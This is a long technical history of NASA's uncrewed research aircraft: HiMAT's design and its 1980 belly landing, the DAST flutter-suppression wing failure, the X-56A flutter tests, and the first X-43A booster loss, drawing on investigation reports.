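Because HiMAT carried no pilot, the team accepted more risk to fly sooner. According to NASA's fact sheet, they relied heavily on unproven design software and drastically cut wind-tunnel testing. Putnam and Robinson counted 525 hours of tunnel testing during HiMAT's aerodynamic development. R. Dale Reed put the average for a new aircraft in 1970 at about 12,000 hours, although a research vehicle doesn't need all the testing that a production aircraft does.

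Early results from the remaining tunnel tests showed that the design had too much drag and behaved erratically at high angles of attack. Rockwell widened the outer wing, angled the canards upwards, and added fins below the wing to restore the sideways stability that the new canards had reduced.

Before building the HiMAT vehicles, the team skipped scale-model tests for flutter and measurements of how the new composite materials behaved. It relied on calculations instead (Deets, DeAngelis and Lux, *HiMAT Flight Program*, 1986).

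Engineers also had little confidence in their predictions of how HiMAT would handle. *The Role of Simulation in the Development and Flight Test* (Evans and Schilling, 1984) explains that the first set of aerodynamic data came mostly from calculation, and that a small wind-tunnel test then produced very different values. The control laws depended on these data, so the project office chose to fly a stable aircraft first. Technicians made it stable by adding lead ballast to move the centre of gravity forward, and engineers used the early flights to take measurements they had not taken on the ground.

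This took up much of the programme. HiMAT did not fly with the control laws for reduced stability until the 13th of its 26 flights. Skipping ground tests brought the first flight forward, but the team then had to use flights to make some of the missing measurements.

### What the predictions got right and wrong

Deets and colleagues compared the predictions with the flight results. Some of the main ones were:

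| Quantity | Prediction or goal | Flight result, or estimate corrected with flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic turn at Mach 1.4 | 3 g for 3.5 minutes | 4 g, with enough fuel for the same time |
| Wingtip twist in the 8-g turn | 9° | 7° |
| Time for a pitch disturbance to double at Mach 0.9 | 0.18 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Time for a pitch disturbance to double at Mach 0.4 | 0.27 seconds | 0.45 seconds |

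Both times are for the aircraft without help from its computers and with its centre of gravity at the design position. At Mach 0.9, the original data implied that the aircraft would go out of control in a fraction of a second, while the corrected data implied that a pilot could probably have managed it unaided. That error was on the safe side, but HiMAT also had less directional stability (the tendency to keep its nose pointing into the airflow) than predicted, and the predicted value was already unusually low. Engineers had to redesign the control laws for roll and yaw.

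The wing twisted about 20 percent less under load than the software had predicted. Deets and colleagues thought the most likely cause was an error in the assumed properties of the composite, since the team did not test samples until after the shortfall appeared. Air also separated from the wingtip in the hardest turns, which further reduced the load and the twist. The missing twist reduced performance by only about 0.05 g. A wing with an ordinary fibre arrangement would have twisted by 6 to 7 degrees, almost as much as the tailored one. The tailored arrangement had a negligible effect on overall performance and made the wing harder to build.

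A more dangerous surprise came on the second and third flights, when vibrations in the canards died away so slowly that engineers thought flutter might begin near Mach 0.95. They found that the control surfaces had too much play because the linkage bolts were much looser than specified. After technicians tightened the bolts, damping rose to several times its earlier value. A scale model might not have revealed this fault, which came from how technicians had assembled the full vehicle.

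HiMAT first performed 8-g manoeuvres in February 1982, and Kempel and Earls (1988), in *Flight control systems development and flight test experience*, reported that it achieved its goal of a sustained 8-g turn. Deets and colleagues were more cautious. HiMAT never flew with its centre of gravity as far back as the design required, so they relied partly on the trend from more forward positions when they expressed "strong confidence" that the aircraft could have exceeded the goal. Their inference is reasonable, because the sustained loads matched the predictions at the furthest-back position flown.

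Deets and colleagues concluded that the flights had validated current design tools. The evidence supports that conclusion for air pressure on the wings, where newer software agreed very well with the measurements, but not for stability or twist. They acknowledged that HiMAT had reached its goals because some technologies performed better than predicted and made up for others that performed worse. They also could not show that combining the technologies brought any extra benefit. That would have required several detailed designs, each with different technologies removed, and the programme did not include this work.

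### Three places to fly it from

In normal flight, a pilot on the ground flew HiMAT much like the F-15 model. The F-15 model had a simpler single-channel control system and parachutes as a backup, but HiMAT had to land on skids on the lakebed even after a failure.

HiMAT therefore carried two small computers, one of which could fly the aircraft without the ground computers. This backup system could recover from extreme attitudes, circle, climb, descend, turn and land. A controller chose a manoeuvre with switches and a nine-position joystick, and the computer carried it out. During a landing, the computer managed speed and descent using a radar altimeter, so the controller had little to do except steer.

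The backup took over automatically if the radio signal disappeared or certain equipment failed. The pilot on the ground or an engineer in the back seat of a TF-104G jet flying nearby could also select it. If the ground cockpit could no longer control the vehicle, the engineer could fly it back.

NASA also added an autopilot for research manoeuvres. Some of HiMAT's tests needed precision more than the versatility that Reed valued in a test pilot. In one, the aircraft had to tighten a turn steadily while holding its Mach number. The autopilot did this more smoothly than the pilot, so engineers got cleaner measurements of when the wings began to shake. HiMAT had little time to repeat a manoeuvre. Its volume was less than a tenth of the full-size fighter's, which left little room for fuel, so an average flight lasted about half an hour. Deets and colleagues estimated that it needed more than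 twice as many flights as a full-size aircraft to gather the same data.

### The flight of 8 July 1980

The backup system had its hardest test on HiMAT's fifth flight, which Bill Dana flew from the ground cockpit. According to Merlin, the B-52 released the vehicle at about 13,700 metres, and Dana flew it through a series of sideslips at up to Mach 0.9 while descending to 7,600 metres. He was about to accelerate when the backup system took over without a command. Warning lights showed that one of the two units that decoded radio commands had failed.

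HiMAT was then more than 90 kilometres from Edwards Air Force Base. Mission controllers advised Dana not to try the primary system again, so Dana turned back towards the base, dumped fuel and descended. Steve Ishmael and Vic Horton came alongside in a TF-104G. HiMAT handled as it had in the simulator until Dana tried to lower the landing gear at about 300 metres. Ishmael reported that the gear had not come down.

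Dana climbed away to 1,500 metres and worked the switch again. Horton, in the back seat of the jet, then took control but could not lower the gear either. Fuel was running low, and after about 17 seconds Dana took control back. HiMAT landed on its belly at 185 knots, about 340 kilometres per hour, and slid for just over a kilometre. The backup system controlled the landing, and Dana made only small steering corrections.

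Investigators traced the first failure to a rubberised gasket with tiny pieces of metal embedded in it. Metal debris from the gasket had disabled the decoder and tripped its circuit breaker. The landing gear failed for an unrelated reason. The procedure for lowering it did not work with a new version of the software, which engineers had not adequately tested. This fault affected both sets of controls, so the second controller did not protect against it.

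The manufacturer replaced the gaskets, and engineers fitted stronger circuit breakers. They gave the ground pilot an emergency switch that bypassed the automatic encoding of commands. The engineer in the chase aircraft now had to hold the gear switch in each position for two full seconds. Investigators also recommended testing every radio command with one or both decoders switched off.

Deets and colleagues report almost no damage, while Merlin calls the damage substantial but repairable and lists damaged skin panels, destroyed fairings and antennas torn from the belly. Landis records that the vehicle flew again on 10 October.

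### Too valuable to lose

HiMAT's designers had to ensure that no single failure would destroy the vehicle. They duplicated the computers, hydraulics, electrical systems and radio receivers, and fitted three of each sensor needed for control. This equipment had to work together and switch over correctly when something broke, so engineers also had to test the failures. They spent about 2,200 hours on simulations before the first flight. The most elaborate simulation connected ten computers to the vehicle itself.

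HiMAT was the most complex vehicle Dryden had yet flown. The programme lasted about ten years, which was typical for a crewed research aircraft, while the F-15 model's lasted two or three. Landis repeats an engineer's complaint that each flight occupied almost the whole pilots' office. Two people flew the B-52, one sat in the ground cockpit, two flew in the TF-104G and sometimes another flew a second chase aircraft. A flight could put five people in the air even though HiMAT itself carried no pilot.

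The $17.3 million price of the two vehicles covered only Rockwell's contract. The vehicles were incomplete on delivery, and Deets and colleagues put the cost of getting both ready to fly at about $40 million in 1984 dollars. They considered this reasonable, since a full-size research aircraft such as the X-29 cost more than $100 million. But it was more than NASA had expected, because early estimates assumed that a lighter aircraft would be cheaper, and software for a small aircraft can cost as much as for a large one.

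Merlin counts 24 transfers to backup control, at least one of them deliberate. The first vehicle had 12 in its first three flights, mostly because its receivers lost the signal when the aircraft was at certain angles to the transmitter. Engineers fixed this by combining the signals from two receivers. The failure on 8 July was the only one that prevented a return to primary control, and it led to the only landing on the backup system.

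NASA lost neither vehicle in 26 flights, and without the backup system it would probably have lost the first one on 8 July. The other transfers to the backup are weaker evidence for so much redundancy, because a simpler autopilot might have coped with a temporary loss of signal. A cheap vehicle would have needed less protection, but HiMAT had become too expensive to lose, partly because of its protective systems.

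Deets and colleagues noted another disadvantage of using an uncrewed aircraft. Test pilots had less reason to argue for further work with it, and this was "undoubtedly a factor" in the flights ending fairly early.

### What later aircraft gained

NASA's fact sheet credits HiMAT with much of the technology in the X-29, including its canards and composite wing. The X-29 was a crewed aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. Merlin makes nearly the same claim but cites the fact sheet, so this isn't independent support. NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a history of the X-29, says general advances in composites and computer flight control during the 1970s made such an aircraft possible.

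A more specific connection between HiMAT and the X-29 is Grumman's losing entry in the HiMAT competition. According to *Mason's Perspective on the X-29*, Grumman's engineers adapted a wind-tunnel model with variable-sweep wings so that the wings swept forward, and they found no obvious reason to give up the idea. Grumman went on to build the X-29. The competition therefore helped start the work, but this isn't evidence that the X-29 depended on anything learned from flying Rockwell's vehicles.

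HiMAT's effect on design tools is easier to trace. Putnam and Robinson reported that Rockwell's engineers were the first, as far as they knew, to try a program called TSO for designing composite wings. The first attempts were not fully successful but led to many improvements, and TSO became a trusted tool for early design work. Wind-tunnel measurements of HiMAT also led engineers to extend the software that predicted airflow near the speed of sound.

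Landis calls HiMAT's contributions "mixed" and lists several later programmes that drew on it, including the one that produced the F-22 fighter. The list covers control systems and composites in general terms and names no part or method that the F-22 took from HiMAT. The fact sheet also points to the wide use of winglets on private and commercial aircraft, but gives no evidence that HiMAT's experiments led to it.

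## DAST: flying towards the speed at which a wing flutters

Loose bolts brought HiMAT's canards close to flutter. In the Drones for Aerodynamic and Structural Testing (DAST) programme, NASA set out to reach flutter, using a research wing designed to be prone to it. Engineers wanted to know how well they could predict flutter near the speed of sound, and whether fast-moving control surfaces could stop it.

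### How a wing draws energy from the air

A wing can bend, moving its tip up and down, and twist along its length. Each motion has its own natural frequency. At low speed, both motions die away after a bump because the air and the structure absorb their energy. But twisting changes the wing's angle of attack, and so the lift that bends it. As the aircraft speeds up, the air forces grow and bring the two frequencies closer, until the wing bends and twists in one combined motion. If the front edge tilts up while the wing is rising and down while it is falling, the air pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving and adds energy on every cycle.

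Engineers track this with the damping ratio, ζ. Each cycle multiplies the size of the vibration by about e^(−2πζ), so at a ratio of 0.04 the vibration shrinks by about 22 percent per cycle. The flutter speed is the speed at which the ratio reaches zero and the vibration no longer dies away. Above that speed the ratio is negative and the vibration grows.

### Measuring damping in steps

In aviation's early years, pilots tested for flutter by flying a new aircraft to its maximum speed. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, traces the first formal method to Germany, where the researcher Von Schlippe began shaking aircraft at their natural frequencies at a series of speeds in 1935. The vibration grows steeply as the damping disappears, so plotting its size against speed should give warning of flutter. The method worked until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered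 and crashed during a test. The probable causes were weak shaking equipment and poor measurements.

Test teams still shake the structure, measure its response and estimate the damping, then extrapolate it to the next speed before letting the pilot fly that fast. *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026) describes such extrapolation as typical when manufacturers certify an aircraft.

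Kehoe gives three reasons why the tests remain hazardous. An aircraft has to fly close to its flutter speed before the signs of flutter are clear, damping measured at lower speeds is a poor predictor of damping at higher speeds, and a stable wing can become unstable within a few knots. Gentle shaking can also fail to reveal flutter. In one test in the 1950s, rudder movements produced no flutter in an aircraft's fin, but small rocket thrusters set it off 5 knots slower.

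### A wing designed to flutter

For DAST, NASA used the Firebee II, a supersonic target drone from US Navy stock. Boeing built a swept research wing for it, 4.3 metres across, with a supercritical section (a shape that delays strong shock waves near the speed of sound). The designers deliberately gave the wing's flutter a rapid onset, which Murrow described as "explosive" in *Status and Future Plans of the Drones for Aerodynamic and Structural Testing*.

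The wing was stiffer in twist than Boeing had predicted, so engineers added about 0.9 kilograms of lead shot to each tip to keep the flutter speed within the range the aircraft could fly. The weights could be dropped in an emergency, which was supposed to raise the flutter boundary by a tenth of a Mach number.

The wing also carried an active flutter suppression system. Accelerometers sensed the vibration, onboard electronics calculated a response, and hydraulic actuators moved the ailerons to oppose the motion. The ailerons were free for this because the Firebee steered with its tail. The wing was expected to flutter at 10 to 20 cycles a second, far too fast for a pilot to counter by hand. The system was meant to raise the flutter speed by 20 percent. If designers could trust such a system, they could build lighter wings, because they would need less structure to prevent flutter.

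The ailerons could shake the wing as well as steady it. Bennett and Abel's *Application of a Flight Test and Data Analysis Technique to Flutter* describes how engineers on the ground used them to vibrate the wing at a frequency that rose from 10 to 40 cycles a second over seven seconds. A ground computer then estimated the damping. Between test points, while the drone accelerated, the ailerons briefly jolted the wing every three or four seconds, and engineers judged the response by eye from a paper chart. They had to work quickly because a flight lasted only 20 to 30 minutes.

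### The flight of 12 June 1980

DAST-1 had flown twice before. A receiver failure ended the first flight after about eight minutes. The second, in March 1980, provided good measurements with the suppression system off, and these suggested that the wing would flutter at a lower Mach number than engineers had calculated. By then engineers also knew that the original control law could not deliver the extra 20 percent. The actuators did not respond as the mathematical model had assumed, and filters added to keep the system stable in the hangar had used up some of the margin. They rewrote the control law before the third flight.

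On that flight Tom McMurtry, in the ground cockpit, took the drone to about 4,600 metres and completed four test points between Mach 0.675 and 0.775. John Edwards, who had helped develop the F-15 model's control system, monitored the wing from another room. Merlin writes that Edwards cleared McMurtry to accelerate to Mach 0.825, which was the actual Mach number, while the target reading on the instruments was 0.80. Two other engineers pointed out that the figure in the flight plan was 0.80. The drone was already gaining speed, and when McMurtry asked which number was right, Edwards told him to slow down.

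McMurtry cut the throttle and pulled back on the stick, but sustained vibration had begun near Mach 0.817. At first the wing shook at about 19 cycles a second. Then the ailerons reached the limit of their travel, and the frequency dropped to about 14.5, probably because the wing was now vibrating almost as if it had no suppression system. Within two more cycles, about a seventh of a second, the vibration quadrupled, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about −0.11.

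Edwards called for McMurtry to end the test. McMurtry dropped the tip weights, but this had no effect. The right wing broke up at Mach 0.827, less than six seconds after the vibration began.

The drone rolled rapidly to the right and did not respond to the controls. McMurtry sent the parachute command 15 seconds after the wing failed. By then, the pressure of the oncoming air was almost five times the drag parachute's design value. An attachment broke, the main parachute never fully opened, and the drone crashed in low hills west of Cuddeback Dry Lake.

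### The missed warning

The investigation traced the loss to a factor of 0.5 that Boeing's engineers included twice when they converted the suppression system's mathematical design into a block diagram. The system was supposed to halve the accelerometer signal once for symmetric flutter, in which both wings move together. Because of the error, the system's gain, meaning how far it moved the ailerons for a given vibration, was half what it should have been.

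This mistake alone should not have destroyed the drone, because NASA's specification required the system to work at anything from half to twice its intended gain. But analyses with updated models predicted that it would not meet this requirement in some flight conditions.

Engineers might not have predicted the flutter even if they had known about the error. Murrow reported that calculations made after the flight showed the wing becoming unstable just above Mach 0.8 at half gain, but only with vibration frequencies from a computer model of the structure. Calculations with frequencies measured on the real aircraft on the ground showed no instability, and nobody yet understood why.

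The remaining protection was the damping measured in flight. Bennett and Abel later analysed the recordings and found that, at the gain actually used, the damping trend pointed to flutter near Mach 0.80. The estimates available during the flight had not shown this rapid onset, probably in part because time was limited and the ground computer treated the wing's response as a single vibration, while the later analysis separated several. Bennett and Abel had the advantage of knowing how the flight ended, but their result suggests that the data needed for a warning had reached the ground before McMurtry accelerated.

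Gilyard and Edwards (1983) gave a more favourable account in *Real-time flutter analysis of an active flutter-suppression system*, saying that the real-time analysis had provided "reliable damping estimates". That may be true of most test points, but the estimates were not good enough for deciding whether to accelerate, and Edwards was the engineer who had cleared the acceleration.

Having nobody aboard probably saved a life, since a pilot would have had less than six seconds to act before losing a wing. The engineers would have had the same damping estimate with a pilot aboard, and the same reason to think the next speed was safe. There is little sign that the empty aircraft made them reckless. Investigators judged the step-by-step procedure consistent with good practice, though they recommended reconsidering the size of the steps and how much to rely on the suppression system.

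James Neher, the safety office's representative on the investigation board, refused to sign its report. Neher thought the argument over the gain was distracting from the greater problem of "recognizing during flight when catastrophe is imminent but preventable". The heavy workload had delayed the damping calculations, and the control room did not display Mach number prominently. Neher wanted a continuous display of the damping ratio, with lights and sounds to signal when to stop. This was sensible, because preflight checks will always miss some errors. However, the alarms would have depended on the damping estimate, which was part of the problem on 12 June.

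The board called for tests of the whole suppression system, from sensor to aileron. Feeding in a known signal at the sensor end would probably have exposed the halved response at the aileron. Dryden's director, Isaac Gillam, agreed to better displays, calibration and test procedures. Engineers were to add a speed brake and make the tip weights release faster. Gillam rejected major changes to the parachute system as a poor use of money and accepted the remaining risk of explosive flutter.

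Most of the research data survived because the drone had been sending it to the ground throughout the flight. Gilyard and Edwards reported that the flights had clearly defined the wing's flutter boundary without suppression at two altitudes. The measurements were also cleaner than those from NASA's wind tunnel, where turbulence had made detailed tests of such systems difficult. With the suppression system on, engineers could work out how the wing would have behaved without it. But in one set of results, the two damping estimates closest to zero, which mattered most for safety, were scattered.

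### The second drone

Milt Thompson, by then Dryden's chief engineer, wrote that NASA had obtained five Firebees "because we collectively expected to lose a vehicle". But there was only one research wing, so the crash interrupted the flights for more than two years. The airframe was beyond repair, but technicians rebuilt the wing, reusing nearly all its electronics, and fitted it to another Firebee.

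This second drone, DAST-2, flew in November 1982, but unexplained vibrations and control problems cut the flight short. The team called off the next three attempts. On 1 June 1983 a DC-130 transport released the drone at about 5,500 metres. Its drag parachute opened immediately, and the main parachute came away while still packed in its canister. The drone fell into a field and destroyed a small patch of alfalfa.

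Investigators found that several faults had combined. An electrical spike, probably caused by the connector pulling apart at launch, had put the drone into recovery mode. The same problem may have gone unnoticed on earlier flights because the drone did not respond to commands for the first three seconds after release, a delay that engineers had since removed. A timer that should have held back the drag parachute for ten seconds failed, and the checklist omitted a step for resetting the recovery system. A short circuit had also probably fired the bolts that released the main parachute. Even if the rest of the flight had gone perfectly, this fault would have destroyed the drone as soon as the pilot ordered a normal recovery.

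Neher argued that the Firebee had proved neither quick nor simple to use. He proposed alternatives, including a converted jet fighter that could carry a pilot for routine checks and fly without one for the dangerous tests. A review committee rejected such options, partly because NASA had invested heavily in a second research wing that fitted only the Firebee. The committee wanted two drones and two sets of wings for any further flights. It also worried that limits on flying uncrewed aircraft over populated areas might make flights from Edwards virtually impossible. NASA instead ended the programme after seven flights in ten years.

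### The X-56A

Lockheed Martin later built two X-56A aircraft for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which shared the flight research with NASA. Miller (2022) explained in *X-56 Flight Test and Lessons Learned* that designers normally give an aircraft enough structure to prevent flutter up to 15 percent above its maximum design dive speed. The X-56A was meant to show whether a control system could provide some of that margin.

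Each aircraft was a tailless flying wing with a span of 8.5 metres, two small jet engines and ten control surfaces along its rear edge. It could take stiff wings, for checking the aircraft itself, or flexible wings that would flutter at speeds it could easily reach. A flying wing has little inertia in pitch, so its nose can bob up and down at nearly the same frequency as its wings bend. The two motions can then reinforce each other, which engineers call body freedom flutter.

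The first X-56A made eight flights with stiff wings. On 19 November 2015, it crashed just after takeoff on its first attempt to fly with flexible wings. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-56A crashes during flight test* (2015) reported no injuries. According to FlightGlobal, the flight was planned only as a low-speed check-out.

Miller blamed the way the aircraft left the ground. As its weight moved from the wheels to the wings, the lift acted well ahead of the main wheels and pitched the nose up sharply. Takeoffs with the stiff wings had been violent for the same reason. The flexible wings then bent upwards, which briefly reduced the lift at their swept-back tips and pitched the nose up further. Video of the wings suggested that this further pitching was probably enough to stall the aircraft. Burnett and Schaefer added in *The Making of a MAD MUTT* that the control system also reacted more slowly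 than it had with the stiff wings.

NASA's own X-56A had already crumpled its nose gear on landing. Engineers moved the main wheels forward, made the aircraft sit nose-higher, and built a simulator that modeled how the wings bend. In Miller's view, takeoff and landing were riskier than the flutter tests, partly because the landing gear had been designed to suit parachute landings.

NASA first flew the X-56A's flexible wings successfully on 31 August 2017. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team raised the speed 10 knots at a time, then 5 near the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, the team used the outer control surfaces to give the wings a quarter-second jolt. They continued only if the damping ratio, with the control system working, was above 0.04.

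DAST-1 had gone through four test points in one flight, but the X-56A took several flights to test each new speed. Between flights, engineers calculated how far the control system was from instability. They required a gain margin of more than 3 decibels, so the gain could be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 without causing instability. DAST's gain was wrong by a factor of 2, or 6 decibels, so the X-56A might not have survived the same mistake. But the team measured the margin in flight and would probably have noticed a mistake of that size before raising the speed.

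To predict flutter, the team used a formula that Zimmerman and Weissenburger had published in 1964. It combines the frequencies (ω₁ and ω₂) and decay rates (β₁ and β₂) of the two interacting motions in one number, F:

F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂[(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²] − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]²

If either motion stops decaying, its β is zero. The middle term then disappears, the other two cancel, and F is zero. The team plotted F against airspeed and extended the curve to the point where it would reach zero. Predictions made from low speeds were far off, but those made at 10 knots below the flutter speed were accurate to within 1 knot.

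Without the control system, the X-56A's damping reached zero at 111 knots with little fuel and at 114 knots with a full load. The aircraft flew on to 120 knots while its control system suppressed the flutter. To confirm the danger was real, engineers jolted the wings and then froze all the control surfaces for up to three or four oscillations. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the third oscillation was already approaching the test limits. When the control system came back on, the motion died away.

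This is strong evidence that active suppression worked, because the same aircraft was unstable without it and stable with it. The extra speed was modest. Miller puts it at 10 percent, but the speeds that Schaefer and colleagues give work out at 5 to 8 percent. The control system also needed repeated adjustment, and the team stopped using some control surfaces because the models of their effects were poor. Engineers still could not explain some of the differences between the models and the aircraft's behaviour. DLR's *Flutter suppression* reports that researchers in a later European project updated their model with test measurements, and that a final flight without suppression confirmed the flutter speed the model predicted.

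Northrop Grumman later built new wings for the X-56A's centre body. The resulting aircraft, the X-56B, was destroyed shortly after takeoff in July 2021 (MilitaryLeak, *NASA's X-56B Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Destroyed During Research Test Flight*, 2021). Miller thought the programme had taken too much risk before it lost the first X-56A and too little afterwards, when losing the only one left would have ended the research. Miller concluded that three aircraft would probably have been about right, since an airframe this size costs little compared with years of engineers' time.

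## The X-43A: a scramjet tested over a cleared stretch of ocean

NASA built three X-43A aircraft to find out whether a scramjet could propel an aircraft. Nobody had yet flown this type of engine as an integral part of an aircraft. NASA expected each X-43A to fly once and then sink in the Pacific. An onboard computer flew the X-43A from separation to splashdown, whereas pilots in a ground cockpit had flown the F-15 model, HiMAT and DAST.

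The flights also brought a new danger, because each X-43A reached its test speed on the nose of a solid-fuel rocket that could fly far off course. NASA therefore had to protect the public as well as its own crews.

### How a scramjet works

A jet engine has to compress air before burning fuel in it. A turbojet does this with spinning blades. A ramjet has no blades and relies on its own speed. Its inlet slows the oncoming air to below the speed of sound, which compresses it. Slowing the air also heats it, and above about Mach 6 the heat would damage the vehicle. A scramjet, short for supersonic combustion ramjet, slows the air less, so the air stays supersonic throughout the engine and heats up less.

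The difficulty is keeping a flame alight in such a fast stream of air, which Merlin says NASA engineers compared to lighting a match in a hurricane. At Mach 7, air travels the length of the 3.7-metre X-43A in about two thousandths of a second. Peebles explains in *The X-43A Flight Research Program* that the fuel pipes and flame holders of an ordinary ramjet would cause shock waves and drag. A scramjet's fuel injectors are therefore in its walls, and a small step in the wall creates an eddy where the flame can keep burning. The X-43A burned hydrogen, which it lit with silane, a gas that ignites on contact with air.

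The airframe is also part of the engine. The underside of the nose compresses the air before it reaches the inlet, and the sloping underside of the tail acts as the upper half of the exhaust nozzle. Engineers therefore can't simply attach such an engine to an aircraft and measure the two separately.

Scramjets are attractive because they take their oxygen from the air, while rockets have to carry their own. Engineers compare engines by specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a kilogram of propellant can produce a thrust equal to its own weight. According to Peebles, a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen has a specific impulse of just over 400 seconds. A hydrogen scramjet could in theory reach more than 3,000 seconds at Mach 7 and more than 2,000 at Mach 10.

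NASA had planned to fly a scramjet much earlier, on the crewed X-15A-2 rocket plane. In October 1967 the plane carried a dummy engine to Mach 6.7. Heat from the dummy's shock waves burned through the fin that held it, and the plane never flew again. NASA tested the real engine in wind tunnels instead, where its drag cancelled out the little thrust it produced.

### What wind tunnels could not settle

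Engineers ran 710 engine tests on the ground for the Mach 7 flights alone. To reproduce Mach 7, a wind tunnel has to heat its air, which changes what the air contains. One NASA tunnel burned methane, which added water vapour and carbon dioxide. Another used an electric arc, which added nitric oxide, and it could reach only half the dynamic pressure of the planned flight. Dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density multiplied by the square of its speed, determines how hard the air pushes on a vehicle.

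The methane tunnel was large enough for a complete flight engine attached to a full-size copy of the X-43A's underside. But some of this assembly stuck out of the smoothest part of the flow, and the strut holding it up caused interference. Engineers could study the flow through the engine but could not measure the force on the whole vehicle well, so they still had to calculate whether the engine's thrust would exceed the aircraft's drag.

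At Mach 10, no available tunnel could sustain a continuous flow, so engineers used a shock tunnel, in which a diaphragm bursts and sends a single pulse of gas past the engine. The steady part of the pulse lasted three thousandths of a second, long enough for about nine metres of air to pass. The engine was still close to room temperature when the test ended.

### From the B-52 to the sea

The X-43A was 1.5 metres wide and weighed about 1,360 kilograms. In *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill describe the sequence for a Mach 7 flight, which began about 90 kilometres off the coast of southern California.

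| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The B-52 releases the booster with the X-43A on its nose |
| 5 seconds | The booster ignites |
| About 95 seconds | Four explosive bolts fire, and two pistons push the X-43A clear |
| 2.5 seconds after separation | The engine door opens, and the aircraft takes measurements for 5 seconds without fuel |
| Next 11 seconds | The scramjet burns |
| Next 4 seconds | The aircraft takes measurements without fuel again |
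| Next 17 seconds | The control surfaces make small test movements, and then the door closes |
| 10 to 12 minutes after release | The aircraft hits the ocean |

The measurements without fuel gave engineers a baseline for the drag, so they could work out how much thrust the engine added.

Some people on the project wanted to recover the aircraft after its flight to see what hypersonic flight had done to it. One proposal was to put skids on its back and land it upside down on a runway. Peebles's *Learning from Experience* reports that managers refused because the changes would have been extensive and would have put the engine test at risk. Instead, the X-43A radioed down about 1,100 measurements. It soon passed beyond the ground stations' horizon, so Navy P-3 patrol aircraft relayed its signals.

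The X-43A had few backup systems. Griffin Corpening, one of the project's chief engineers, told Peebles that a single broken component or loose wire at the wrong moment would have lost the mission.

### A booster that seemed proven

The booster was the first stage of the Pegasus, a rocket that launches small satellites from beneath an aircraft. A normal release, at about 12,200 metres and Mach 0.8, would have taken it to Mach 10, too fast for the first two flights. Engineers considered removing about 600 kilograms of propellant but rejected the idea because it would have amounted to a second research programme. They chose to release the booster at about 7,300 metres and Mach 0.5, so that it would use up the extra energy in thicker air. The accident board instead attributed the low release to a limit on the weight the B-52 could carry.

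Nobody had flown a Pegasus this way. The project tested the arrangement in a wind tunnel, using an existing model of the Pegasus fitted with a model X-43A, and filled gaps in the data by drawing straight lines between measurements. The tests showed no problem.

Engineers gave separation far more attention. The X-43A had to leave the booster at nearly Mach 7 while the air pushed hard on both. Losing the weight on its nose would change the booster's balance, and engineers feared the booster might pitch up and hit the aircraft. They studied this in several wind tunnels and with several computer programs, then fired the separation system on the ground using a real X-43A airframe. They found that part of the adapter between the two vehicles, which was supposed to swing down out of the way, would have created shock waves that threw the X-43A out of control, so they fixed that part in place.

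Peebles argues that the team worried about separation because it was exotic and accepted the booster because it was familiar. This fairly describes where the testing effort went, but the team knew the booster posed a risk and did not do enough tests to find out how large it was. Corpening later listed the booster's untried flight path among the known risks, and said that everyone on the project had been ready to fly. Independent reviewers at Dryden had also asked the project 80 questions and closed all of them before launch.

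### 2 June 2001

The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) reconstructs the first flight from radioed data. The B-52 released the booster 75 minutes after takeoff, and the motor lit 5.2 seconds later. Eight seconds after release, the booster began to pull up into its climb.

At about 11.5 seconds it started to roll from side to side, two and a half times a second, and each roll was larger than the one before. The autopilot moved the fins to stop the rolling, but its corrections were too strong and made it worse. At 13 seconds, after fewer than four rolls, the motor that moved the rudder reached its current limit and stalled. Without a working rudder, the booster swung more than 8 degrees sideways. At 13.5 seconds the air overloaded the right-hand fin, which broke off. The left fin, the rudder and then the wing followed.

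The booster was still below the speed of sound. It kept burning as it corkscrewed down towards the clouds, and the Navy's range controllers destroyed it 48.6 seconds after release, before the scramjet had started.

The wreckage sank in about 370 metres of water, and NASA didn't try to recover it. Investigators had to work from the data, so they drew up a tree of everything that could have gone wrong and checked 613 possible faults. They found 11 that had contributed to the loss and 3 more that might have.

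### How small errors used up the safety margin

The main problem was the autopilot's gain, which was so high that each correction overshot and made the next swing bigger. The table shows how far the gain could have risen before the booster became unstable.

| Margin in roll | Decibels | Possible increase in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before the flight | 8 | 2.5 times |
| Required | 6 | 2 times |
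| Recalculated with corrected models | Less than 2 | Less than 1.26 times |

The required margin would have covered an error as large as the undetected one in DAST's flutter suppression system. The project believed its margin exceeded the requirement, but it was actually much smaller than required.

Several mistakes had inflated the figure. The computer models represented the fins and their drive mechanism as stiffer than they were and misrepresented some of the electronics. Engineers had made an error entering wind-tunnel data into the aerodynamic model, and had misread other results because they had too few measurements. They had also added heat protection to the booster that changed its outer shape but had not updated the shape in the model.

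Thicker air made these errors matter more. At Mach 1 the dynamic pressure was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a normal Pegasus flight, so the air pushed on the fins roughly twice as hard. Peebles says an ordinary Pegasus is also unstable near the speed of sound but passes through that region before the instability can overwhelm its controls. The X-43A's booster stayed in that region longer because it was released lower and slower.

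The simulated booster remained barely stable even with every model corrected. Investigators could reproduce the accident only when they also allowed for uncertainty in values such as the force on a fin. NASA (2003) therefore announced that no single factor had caused the loss. This also explains how the project missed the problem, since an engineer who corrected one of these errors would still have seen a stable booster.

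The investigators measured a real fin drive on the ground and tested a new model in a wind tunnel, which gave them independent evidence for their corrections to the simulation. This evidence matters because they knew what result they were looking for, and a simulation with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any flight. Outsiders can't check how much each error contributed, because NASA withheld the two chapters with the detailed findings, partly because of export controls.

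The board considered the failure to vary the numbers widely enough a separate major contributor. Before the next flight, engineers ran many simulated flights with randomly varied values. Merlin reports that these put the chance of reaching separation at 97 percent, even with conservative assumptions.

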